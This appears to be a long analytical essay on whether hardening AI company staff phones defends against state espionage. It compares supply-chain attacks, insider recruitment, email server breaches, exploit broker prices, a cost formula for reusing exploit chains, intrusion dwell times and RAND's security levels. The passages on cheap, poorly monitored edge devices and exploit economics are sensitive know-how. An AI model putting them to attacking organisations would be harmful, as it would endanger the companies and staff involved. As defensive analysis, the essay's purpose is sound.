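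In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security company that trains other companies' staff to recognise scams, announced that it had hired a North Korean worker who had passed four video interviews and a background check under a stolen identity. The company noticed when the worker's laptop began loading malicious software soon after it arrived, and cut off the laptop's access the same day.

Anthropic listed false job applicants and pressure on its staff as risks in the securities filing it made before its planned sale of shares in 2026. Companies have a legal reason to list risks broadly, so the filing is better evidence that Anthropic takes these threats seriously than of how often such attempts happen or succeed.

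Phone hardening does nothing against a false applicant, who would receive the same hardened phone as everyone else once hired. Better identity checks and in-person interviews would help. Among insider methods, phone hardening is most likely to hinder pressure on an existing employee. Someone who wants to threaten an engineer has to know whom the engineer cares about, where those people live and what the engineer would be ashamed for others to learn. Messages and photographs on a phone are a good source for all of this. But a government with an engineer's parents on its own territory may already know enough, however well the phone is protected.

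### SolarWinds and the reach of one supplier

Attackers can get into a company through its suppliers without any contact with its staff. The standard example is SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. Hackers working for the SVR, the Russian foreign intelligence service also linked to the 2026 phone campaign, got into its systems in 2019. They altered the automated process that turns source code into a finished product, rather than the source code itself, where a programmer might have spotted the change. SolarWinds then signed the updates as genuine and distributed them itself.

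About 18,000 customers installed an update containing the hidden code from March 2020 onwards. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers had then targeted further, fewer than 1% of those customers. They read email at several of these and viewed some of Microsoft's source code.

Such an operation suits a state that wants one AI company's secrets and is willing to gain access to thousands of others as well. An AI company that checks every update for a valid signature would still have accepted this one. Hardening staff phones wouldn't help at that stage, because the malicious code arrives on servers.

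A phone did play a part in the discovery. In late 2020, staff at FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim, saw an alert that someone had added a new phone to an employee's login account. They asked the employee and learned that the phone belonged to the attacker, who had stolen the password and registered the device to pass the second identity check. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion and went public in December, which exposed the operation at the other victims too.

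Hardening the employee's phone would not have prevented that registration, because the attacker never touched the phone. The attack came to light because the new device set off an alert and somebody asked about it. The attacker had got past many defences but still needed a login that looked normal. A spy who could approve the prompt on the employee's own phone would not have had to register another one. Spyware on staff phones could therefore remove one of the few chances to notice a supplier attack, although this too is an inference and no SolarWinds victim has reported it happening.

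### Suppliers that AI companies use

AI companies depend on a lot of outside software, some of it written by a handful of volunteers. They also depend on many contractors, who may hold information that the companies guard closely in their own systems.

In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a data theft from Mixpanel, whose software it used to study how people used its developer website. The attackers tricked Mixpanel with deceptive text messages and exported the names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details of some of OpenAI's business users. They got no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned its users to expect phishing emails.

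The Mixpanel attack went through phones that belonged to a supplier's staff and that OpenAI did not control. A text message that persuades someone to enter a password also does not exploit a flaw in the phone. A physical security key is the better protection against this trick because it works only with the genuine site. An AI company that wants its suppliers to use security keys has to require them in its contracts.

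A more serious case began on 24 March 2026, when attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers connect to AI models from many companies. The added code searched each affected computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. They could publish under LiteLLM's name because they had earlier compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically.

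One victim was Mercor, a start-up that hires specialists to write and grade training material for leading AI companies. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, and Meta paused its projects with the firm. The public does not know what the thieves took about any particular lab. But the instructions a lab gives such a contractor can reveal which skills the lab is trying to teach its models and how it judges answers. These are algorithmic secrets, and the lab has to share them with the contractor to get the work done.

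A week later, attackers whom Google linked to North Korea published poisoned versions of axios, a package (unrelated to the news site) that a huge number of JavaScript programs use. They had deceived its main developer with an invented company and an online meeting, where he installed what seemed to be a needed update that gave them control of his computer. The poisoned versions were available for about three hours.

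In that time an automated process at OpenAI downloaded one. The process was part of the system that signs the company's Mac apps, and it had access to the signing certificate, which Macs use to recognise an app as OpenAI's. Anyone who stole the certificate could have passed off malicious software as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it as a precaution. It found no evidence that they had reached user data.

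The attackers didn't deceive anyone at OpenAI, and staff phones played no part. OpenAI traced the incident to a mistake in its own configuration, which let an automated process fetch the newest version of axios, a popular package, as soon as it appeared. Either waiting a few days before adopting new versions or fixing the exact version in advance would have avoided the problem. The advice for phones is different, and prompt updating is the most useful habit there, because Apple tests and signs what it sends to iPhones, whereas one person with a compromised laptop could publish a new version of axios.

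Contractors may also have access to the models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations. Someone with this kind of access doesn't have the model's weights, and the company can cut them off, but for a few weeks they would have much of what a thief of the weights wants.

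These supplier cases strongly support the objection. Most involved no staff phone at the AI company, and several reached their targets within hours. They are weaker evidence of what a state would gain this way. The LiteLLM attackers looked like criminals seeking any credentials they could sell, and North Korean groups often steal cryptocurrency. None of the public accounts describes an attacker using a poisoned package to find and steal an AI company's research.

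### Break-ins at Microsoft

An attacker who wants a lab's communications can also target the company that stores them. Microsoft runs email for a large share of the world's businesses and governments, and state hackers have broken into its systems twice in recent years.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China began reading mailboxes at 22 organisations, including those of the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The hackers used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge session tokens for other people's accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

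Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion. The State Department's security team discovered it in June because the department paid for more detailed logs than most customers had and the team had set up an alert for unusual mailbox access. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack, and reported that the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

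The hackers took the emails from the server, without needing a password, a phone or any action by a victim. An official with a perfectly protected phone therefore lost the same emails as one with an old, unpatched phone. If an AI company keeps its email with an outside provider, phone hardening protects only one of several copies.

The SVR's hackers got into Microsoft in late November 2023. They tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked, on an old test system that had no second identity check. The test account controlled an application with wide permissions over Microsoft's real email system. The hackers used those permissions to read the mail of senior executives and of people in the security and legal teams, partly to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks later. In March it said that the hackers were using secrets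 found in the emails to try to get further into its systems, and had reached some of its source code.

That attack took little effort for a service as capable as the SVR. Hardened phones are unlikely to have protected the executives' emails, since the weak point was a forgotten test account. The attack also shows how one breach can enable others without involving phones, because passwords that people had emailed each other gave access to further systems.

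The Microsoft break-ins could make phone hardening more valuable if staff respond by moving sensitive discussions from email to Signal. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt chats so that the company running the service can't read them, and a break-in at its servers would not expose their contents. The remaining readable copies would be on staff members' own devices, so an intelligence service would have more reason to attack their phones than when email was the easy alternative. Signal also runs on laptops linked to the phone, so those would need the same protection.

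### OpenAI's forum and emails to AI staff

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024.

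Nobody has said publicly how the hacker got in. A stolen login or session token is an obvious way into a messaging system, and either could have come from a phone, but nothing suggests that it did. A single employee's login to a forum like this can expose the ideas of an entire research staff.

If OpenAI's executives were right that the hacker was not working for a state, someone far less capable than a state took algorithmic secrets from the company's forum. A state could presumably have done the same, and nothing about the breach suggested that rivals' forums were safer.

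State-linked attackers have tried to reach OpenAI's staff. In October 2024, the company reported that a group it suspected was based in China had emailed employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender claimed to be a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file that would have given the attackers control of a Windows computer. OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. Those filters don't cover personal accounts, which staff tend to read on their phones, though this file would have been harmless on an iPhone.

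The phishing emails that Proofpoint linked to China went to AI policy experts outside the AI companies, and some were supposedly from an Anthropic employee. An expert who advises a lab or a government may hold plans and communications such as draft rules, private assessments and messages from people inside the companies. A lab can't require these experts to harden their devices or accounts.

Hardening staff phones would have made little difference to this deception. However, spyware could make such emails more convincing, because an attacker who had read a real conversation between the expert and the Anthropic employee could continue it. Protecting an AI company's staff phones therefore also gives some protection to the outsiders they write to.

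### What the attackers took

In two public cases of model weights leaving a company's control, the company had already given copies to outsiders. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leakers therefore didn't have to reach a protected server or hide a large transfer.

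| What was taken | Cases | Likely effect of hardening staff phones |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Leaks from Meta (2023) and Mistral (2024); no public case of theft by a state | None, because people with legitimate copies leaked them |
| Algorithmic secrets | Ding at Google; the OpenAI forum; possibly Mercor | None at Google or Mercor; unknown for the forum |
| Communications and plans | The OpenAI recorder (alleged); SolarWinds victims; both Microsoft break-ins | None on these attacks, but phones hold many of the same conversations |
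| User data and logins | Twitter; Mixpanel; LiteLLM | None, except perhaps where an attacker used messages to deceive staff |

No public case shows attackers stealing an AI company's model weights through a phone, or a state stealing them by any other route. The objection that a state would simply use another route is therefore an extrapolation from thefts of other things. It is reasonable, since the SolarWinds and Microsoft attackers got deep into well-defended organisations, but reading a mailbox is much easier than moving terabytes out of a data centre unnoticed.

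There is strong evidence that attackers can steal algorithmic secrets without compromising phones. Ding alone took thousands of pages, and a hacker whom OpenAI thought was working alone read its internal forum. Phones could expose the same ideas in smaller pieces, through messages and meetings. A company with poor control over its documents would therefore gain more by fixing that before hardening phones.

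Communications are the category that attackers can steal in the most ways without hacking a phone, but also the one for which a phone is most useful to a spy. The same message can sit on a server, a laptop and two phones, and attackers have read such messages from servers. Of the methods in these cases, only the recorder could have captured a spoken conversation, and that allegedly took an employee, several visits to the room and an encrypted home-made device.

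The table's "none" entries also come from a very uneven sample of cases. Companies usually have to report the theft of customers' data, so the Mixpanel breach is public. They often have no such duty when their own research is stolen, and OpenAI did not publicly disclose the forum breach for more than a year. Arrests bring to light insiders who made mistakes or tried to leave the country. Public records would not show an insider who copied a few documents and stayed in the job, or one whom a government quietly removed.

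Phone attacks may be missing from the known cases for a similar reason. Spyware can vanish when a phone restarts, but uploading files to a personal account or logging in to a mailbox leaves records on a company's servers. Investigators can search those records a year later, as Google's did in the Ding case. Known thefts will therefore include more cases like Ding's than phone hacks, even if attackers use both methods equally often.

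Failed and abandoned attempts are also missing from the public record. If an intelligence service failed to hack a researcher's phone and bribed a colleague instead, the public would hear at most about the bribe.

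## What each route costs and how often it is discovered

Supporters of phone hardening argue that it helps even against an attacker who never gives up, because it forces the attacker to use methods that are more expensive and easier to detect. Whether they are right depends on which method the attacker uses instead.

### Published prices for exploits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Phones have several layers of protection, so breaking into one usually takes a chain of exploits. Brokers buy exploits from the researchers who write them and resell them, mostly to governments, and a few publish lists of the prices they offer. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares these lists as they stood in early 2026. TrendAI, the business arm of the security company Trend Micro, also runs Pwn2Own, a contest that pays people to break into fully updated products and then reports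 the flaws to the makers.

The table compares Pwn2Own's 2023 and 2024 prizes with 2024 offers from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates.

| Target | Crowdfense's offer | Pwn2Own prize |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | $250,000 |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Phone browser, one click by the victim | $2–3.5 million | No figure |
| Chrome browser on a computer | $1.5 million | $85,000–200,000 |
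| Windows computer, zero-click chain | $1 million | No figure |
| Web server software such as Apache | $500,000 | No figure |
| Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 | No figure |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | No figure |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000–25,000 |

Phone makers pay for reports too. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward for a zero-click chain from $1 million to $2 million, and for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million. *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the company as saying that bonuses, including one for bypassing Lockdown Mode, can more than double the top reward.

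Brokers' offers for phone exploits have risen steeply. Crowdfense's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, for a zero-click attack by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, raised its offer for a phone exploit chain from $200,000 to $20 million, SecurityWeek reported. It was offering up to $200,000 for a firewall exploit, according to Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*.

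Better phone security probably explains part of the rise in prices. When the price of Android exploits first overtook that of iPhone exploits, CERT-EU (2019), which handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, suggested that improvements to Android might be the reason. But Operation Zero attributed its price increase to high demand, and prices can also rise because more governments want to read phones.

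### Offers and actual prices

Brokers publish these price lists partly to attract sellers, and outsiders can't check what they really pay. RAND's 2017 study, Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, includes an interview with a firm that charged three to five times the published prices of Zerodium, then the best-known broker (quoted in blkstone, *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, 2017). The lists also give what a broker pays the researcher, which may differ greatly from what a government pays the broker.

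Similar exploit chains could also sell for very different sums, because customers generally don't specify which exploits they want and can't inspect one before buying it, and an exploit loses value while its owner looks for a buyer. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes these conditions from inside Margin Research, a New York security firm.

The ranking is more reliable than the figures. Even if the true price of a zero-click iPhone chain were a fifth of Crowdfense's lowest offer and the true price of a firewall exploit were five times the listed one, the phone chain would still cost $1 million and the firewall exploit $500,000.

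This ranking counts against the claim that hardening pushes attackers onto more expensive methods. A spy who gives up on phones and attacks the company's firewall pays far less for the exploit. TrendAI concluded that flaws in firewalls and similar devices are cheap for the access they give, calling them "affordable enough to burn, valuable enough to win". The full cost of the theft is higher than the table suggests, because an intruder who gets through a firewall still has to find the secrets and copy them out, but so does someone who uses a phone to reach model weights.

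Prices for bribing engineers aren't published, but even a $1 million bribe would be only a fifth of Crowdfense's lowest offer for a zero-click iPhone chain. The greater burdens of recruitment are the months of an intelligence officer's time and the risk that the engineer goes to the police.

### One more target for a tool the state already owns

Prices matter less to a service that already has a working exploit chain, because the development money is spent and, as RAND noted, one more operation costs far less. At Crowdfense's prices, an OC4 operation with $10 million would spend at least half its budget on an iPhone chain. If another team at the agency has one, the operation could borrow it instead.

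The usual reply is that each use of an exploit risks exposing it. If a victim captures the exploit and reports it, the maker fixes the flaw, and the service can no longer use the exploit on phones that install the fix. The attackers behind Triangulation lost four zero-days this way.

An exposed tool stays useful against people who haven't updated their phones. The phone attacks that researchers linked to APT29, on visitors to Mongolian government websites in 2023 and 2024 and on a wider public in 2026, all relied on flaws that Apple and Google had already fixed. Some of the code can also be reused in later tools, as the Triangulation framework was in Coruna. Attackers lose most from exposure when all their intended victims update quickly, which gives a company a second reason to insist on updates.

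### How long a zero-day stays secret

A service also loses tools without using them, because other people find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 zero-days collected by a private research group. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). After one year, outsiders had found only about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile.

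Brown, an exploit seller at the firm Exodus, thought these lifetime estimates were too long and put the average nearer one year, with a range of one month to three years, in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The difference may come partly from what each party counted, since a seller's customers want flaws in popular, heavily examined products such as browsers and phones.

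Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND sample was small and possibly unusual. The RAND study also measured how often flaws became public, so it would miss cases where a second intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret. Both the study and Brown's estimate are nearly ten years old.

A phone chain is more fragile than a single flaw because it stops working when any one of its flaws does. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of zero-days, reports that several of the chains investigators found in 2025 used three or more flaws (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). If three flaws each last 6.9 years on average, and each is as likely to be discovered in one month as in any other, the first will fail after about 2.3 years on average. The owner then has to replace that flaw, but not the whole chain.

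### The cost of exposure in figures

The reuse argument and the exposure argument fit into one formula. Suppose a service replaces its chain whenever it stops working. The average yearly cost is then

C = R × (1/L + n × p)

where R is the price of a replacement, L is how many years the chain would last if nobody ever caught it in use, n is the number of targets a year and p is the chance that one use exposes it.

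Suppose R is $7 million and L is 7 years, with invented figures of 20 targets a year and a 1 per cent chance of exposure per target. The yearly cost is then $2.4 million, or $120,000 per target, but one more target adds only p × R, which is $70,000. If the chain lasts only one year, as Brown's estimate suggests, the yearly cost rises to $8.4 million, but one more target still adds $70,000. Short lifetimes therefore make a phone-hacking capability expensive to have, but do little to discourage a service that has one from adding an AI researcher to its targets.

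Hardening can raise p, the chance of discovery. An attack that fails against Lockdown Mode may leave a crash report or a suspicious message that an expert can examine, and a company that regularly checks staff phones is more likely to find it. If p is 5 per cent for a researcher at such a company, adding that researcher costs the service $350,000. A service with an ordinary interest in the company might choose someone else, but that sum would matter little to an OC5 operation with up to $1 billion.

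R understates the loss when a service is using one chain against many people. If the chain is discovered on a researcher's phone, the service could also lose its surveillance of a foreign minister, which may be worth more to it than $7 million. Some services might therefore not use their best chain against any company known to examine its phones. But a government that ranks AI secrets above diplomatic ones would have little reason to hold back.

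Governments that rent spyware have weaker reasons to be careful. In 2025, for the first time in Google's records, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. A vendor spreads the price of a chain over all its customers, so a customer that risks exposing the chain bears only a share of the expected loss, p × R. The vendor and its other customers bear most of it.

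### How long intruders stay in company networks

There are good aggregate figures on the discovery of break-ins to company networks. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate such break-ins, measures dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and detection. The figures below are from Mandiant's 2025 investigations, as reported in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

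| Intrusions | Days before detection |
|---|---|
| All | 14 (median) |
| Cyber espionage | 122 (median) |
| North Korean workers hired under false identities | 122 (median) |
| Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden way into network devices | 393 (average) |

The overall median time to discovery is low partly because extortionists want their victims to know about the intrusion. The attackers announced themselves in 14 per cent of cases. Companies found the evidence themselves in 52 per cent, up from 43 per cent in 2024, and learned of it from an outsider in 34 per cent. Intrusions reported by outsiders had lasted a median of 25 days, compared with nine days for those found internally, according to figures reposted on longform.social.

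A spy who moves from phones to the network is therefore more likely to encounter the company's own monitoring, but may have months to work before being detected. If the chance of detection is the same each day, a median time to detection of 122 days implies about a 16 per cent chance of being caught in the first 30 days, and 4 per cent in the first week. Copying an internal forum could take less than a week. Finding model weights and moving terabytes out takes longer and is more conspicuous, so the risk of detection on the network protects weights better than ideas.

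These medians cover only detected intrusions. Mandiant works for companies that know or suspect they have a problem, so its cases may differ from those at a well-defended AI lab.

The identical median for false employees and espionage hackers weakens the idea that insiders are easy to detect. North Korean workers hold real accounts and do real work, so their activity looks normal. An engineer recruited by a foreign service is a different case but would have the same advantage, and Ding copied Google's files for about a year. Recruitment is most likely to be exposed at the approach, when the engineer can still refuse and report it. An engineer who agrees may then be harder to detect than a hacker.

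### Private phones and company servers

Phone attacks have no equivalent of Mandiant's table. A company can install monitoring software on its laptops that records which programs start and what they connect to. Phone operating systems isolate each app, which protects the owner from malicious apps but also stops a security app from inspecting the system for spyware. If the phone belongs to the employee, the company may have no right to examine it, and the phone's traffic often travels over a mobile network the company can't monitor.

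Apple and Google see much more evidence of phone attacks than an employer does, which is why so many victims first learn of spyware from a warning on their phone. An AI company therefore relies largely on outsiders to discover a phone attack, and on the employee to pass the warning on. It can cheaply improve its chances of finding out by telling staff to report these warnings and by offering to have their phones' diagnostic logs checked after a strange crash or a trip abroad.

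Investigators can search a company's server logs long afterwards, as Google's did in the Ding case, if the company still has them. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, which Mandiant warns is too short to establish how a BRICKSTORM intruder got in. A company that hopes to gain from pushing spies onto its network should keep its logs much longer.

Firewalls and remote-access gateways, often called edge devices, generally can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops, and BRICKSTORM hides on equipment of this kind. TrendAI's prices suggest these devices are also cheap to attack. So the network route a spy is most likely to choose after giving up on phones is also one of the hardest parts of the network to watch.

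### Zero-days that investigators caught

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Of the 90, a record 43 affected business software and equipment, and 15 affected phone operating systems, up from nine. Phones appear a good deal safer by this count, particularly since one attack can chain together three or more flaws, so the 15 might amount to only about five complete attacks.

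The count includes only detected zero-days, and detection is poor on both phones and edge devices. Google's team attributed 14 zero-days to edge devices and thought the true number was higher. The figures therefore can't establish which route attackers use most.

The counts are more useful for showing the direction of change. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the 2025 total, well down from 2021 and 2022, while attacks on operating systems and business products grew. Card fraud shifted in a similar way after cards got chips. The Google team thought browser hardening was working, but added that attackers had become better at hiding, which would also lower the count. An AI company that hardens its phones and then detects no attacks on them will likewise not know whether the hardening worked or the attackers hid better.

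Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in network edge devices and security equipment, while commercial vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. For states that rely on vendors for phone attacks, hardening staff phones therefore closes the route on which they get the most help. But a state like China, whose groups used at least ten zero-days in 2025, already puts much of its effort into other routes.

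### Whether exposure deters a state

The risk of discovery protects a company most if a state fears discovery enough to stop. Most of the hacking groups in the public record have kept going after being exposed. China-linked groups used twice as many known zero-days in 2025 as in 2024, after nearly a decade at the top of Google's list of states that use them. One of these groups, which Google calls UNC5221, exploited a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access gateway. The flaw became public in January 2025, and by mid-March, according to TrendAI, the group was exploiting another flaw in the same product. After its SolarWinds operation was exposed, APT29 went on to attack Microsoft and, according to Google and Sekoia, phones. The spyware maker Intellexa adapted its methods after years of publicity and kept supplying customers.

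One possible exception is North Korea, whose hackers Google linked to five zero-days in 2024 and none in 2025. They may have stopped using zero-days, or used them without being caught. Groups that stop after exposure generate no further reports, so those that continue are over-represented in the public record.

Hackers who work from their own country risk very little personally. An American indictment may limit where they can travel, but it doesn't stop them from hacking. Officers and agents abroad are easier to punish. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in November 2022 that European governments had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. Russia kept operating in Europe, and in 2024 McCallum said it had turned to criminals and other proxies. He argued that this made its operations less professional and easier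 to disrupt, since proxies have no diplomatic immunity.

A service that has to recruit an engineer because phone attacks fail has switched to a worse method, which is the outcome supporters of phone hardening hope for. Its officer may be expelled, and the engineer may go to prison. The engineer may be easier to deter than the government, because Ding's conviction and the arrest at OpenAI are widely known and a person weighing an offer has to think about years in prison, whatever the service thinks of the diplomatic consequences.

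Discovery also helps companies when it doesn't deter attackers. A victim that finds an intruder can shut the intruder out, and a public warning lets other victims check their own systems, as FireEye's did after SolarWinds. Vendors have fixed all 90 zero-days in Google's count for 2025, taking those tools away from attackers.

### What AI has done to the cost of finding flaws

Until recently, finding a serious flaw in a browser or phone took an expert weeks or months. AI models have made it much faster and cheaper during 2026. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web page code. The flaw was not in the models' training data. No model could find it in May. One found it in July for $43, and by September one could find it in 13 minutes for about $4.

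Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws and so benefits from dramatic figures. It also chose a flaw it knew existed, while an attacker has to pay for searches that find nothing. An attacker who finds a flaw in V8 must still turn it into a reliable exploit and get past the phone's other layers of defense. Even so, a change from impossible to $4 in four months is too large for these qualifications to explain.

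Defenders have used the same ability heavily. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google judged that half of the flaws probably found by AI let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. It attributed much of the difference to researchers pointing their AI agents at critical systems.

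Few of these flaws have led to attacks so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thought in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But attackers are catching up. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google reports identifying the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The number of flaws under attack rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Most of the increase came from flaws that makers had already disclosed. Zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11, although August alone had 22.

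Google suspects that attackers use AI to compare a program before and after a fix, which can reveal the flaw that the fix removed. In one case an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were within a week.

For phones, this shortens the time a company can safely allow for updates. Giving staff 30 days to install a fix made some sense when attackers needed weeks to study it. Attackers now move in four days, so the company should require critical updates within a day or two and block phones that miss the deadline from work accounts. Updates can't protect phones from attacks that happen before a fix exists, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploitation in Mandiant's data now begins an average of seven days before the fix comes out. That average doesn't mean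 that most fixes arrive too late, because a minority of flaws exploited long before their fixes could account for it.

AI also changes the calculation for states. d'Antoine calls a secret exploit in heavily searched software a "half-day", because AI models are likely to find the same flaw soon and so it is already partway to becoming public. Buyers also run a greater risk of paying for an exploit that a rival also has. Earlier discovery shortens L in the formula, which raises the yearly cost, but if AI also makes replacements cheaper, R falls, which lowers it. Suppose R drops from $7 million to $700,000 and L from seven years to six months, with the same invented 20 targets and 1 per cent risk. The yearly cost falls from $2.4 million to about $1.5 million, and the cost of one more target falls from $70,000 to $7,000.

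In that case a service would worry much less about losing its tools and would use them on more people, including researchers who had not been worth the risk before. Phone chains could also become more expensive if AI helps Apple and Google remove flaws faster than attackers can find them. d'Antoine expects volatile prices as the market swings between too many exploits and too few. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects software to end up harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous period in which attackers use AI on code that nobody has fixed yet.

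The dangerous period will probably be shorter for phones than for most of what an AI company runs. Apple and Google have the resources to search their own code continuously and can send a fix to every supported phone at once. Makers of firewalls and small open-source packages have fewer people, and their customers often install fixes late. If so, up-to-date phones will become harder to attack relative to the company's other equipment, and more of the attackers who give up on phones will find an easier way in through the network.

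## How security experts rank phone protection among other measures

Security experts who have listed priorities for AI companies put little emphasis on staff phones, partly because most of them focus on protecting model weights, which phones rarely hold. Their lists still help in judging phone hardening because they cover the other attack routes in detail and recommend measures that would limit the damage from a hacked phone.

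### RAND's 38 attack routes

Most later work builds on the study that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts: 14 who worked for leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six government security specialists, six people from the wider security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers listed an attack route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that weren't public.

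RAND sorted the 38 routes into nine categories. None is specifically for phones, but a phone could play a part in most of them.

| Category | Routes | How a staff phone could come into it |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Spyware, as on Kaspersky's iPhones |
| Compromising existing logins | 4 | A criminal moves the owner's number to another phone and receives the login codes |
| Undermining the system that controls access | 4 | No particular role |
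| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | The phone holds a less protected copy of sensitive messages |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | No particular role |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | The microphone picks up a meeting |
| Physical access | 7 | An official makes a traveller unlock the phone |
| Supply chain | 3 | A website's supplier delivers an attack to the phone |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 | Private messages help a recruiter |

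Updates and restricted modes help against spyware, whether it arrives directly or through a supplier. They don't stop a criminal from taking over someone's phone number by deceiving the phone company. They also don't help when the owner is made to unlock the phone. RAND cites the 2017 case of an American NASA scientist whom border officers detained until he unlocked his. Lending travelling staff a nearly empty phone would protect against this better than any setting.

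The experts also estimated how likely a single operation at each attacker level would be to succeed by each route against an ordinary technology company with only SL1 defences. They scored the likelihood from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), with each point covering 20 percentage points.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff, for example by phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
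| Less protected copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

These scores support the objection to phone hardening. In the earlier invented example, the gain against an attacker who tries two routes was 0.20 times the chance that the other route fails. If the other route is bribery, these scores imply a gain of between 0.04 and 0.08 against an OC4 operation and less than 0.04 against an OC5 one.

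A well-run AI company should do better than these scores suggest, because they assume weak defences. RAND also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if much of the work remained. The experts disagreed more about spying through people than about digital attacks, so the score of 4 for bribery reflects a wide range of opinion. If a company limits what one bribed engineer can do, attacks through insiders are less likely to succeed, and phone hardening matters more.

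RAND also gives a reason to doubt that recruitment is as easy to detect as supporters of phone hardening hope. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state, for example by posing as a campaigner for openness to an engineer who thinks the company is too secretive. If the engineer reports the approach, the company learns that somebody is trying to recruit its staff but suspects the wrong people. To invent a story like that, though, the recruiter has to know what the engineer believes, and the engineer's private messages are a good source of that information.

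Colleagues sometimes notice an insider too. A US defence department study that RAND cites found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking material, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covers only convicted employees, so the share among all insiders may be lower.

### Phones in RAND's benchmarks

RAND's benchmark for each security level is a set of measures that would roughly achieve that level. A measure against a particular route appears at the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

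| Level | Measures that affect phones |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Company devices get updates within two weeks where possible; staff can use text messages or an app as a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Personal devices get security updates within seven days or lose access; sensitive work requires a hardware security key |
| SL3 | Personal devices get critical updates within two days; personal phones that don't meet company policy can't join its network |
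| SL4 | No phones in or near the places that hold weights, and tight limits on phones near the company's network |
| SL5 | Guards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material |

Up to SL3, the benchmarks treat phones as devices to keep updated, and at SL4 they add rules to keep phones away. They don't mention Lockdown Mode by name. The closest equivalent is an SL4 requirement that every device with sensitive access give attackers far fewer openings than a standard operating system does. Among laptops, a Chromebook is an example.

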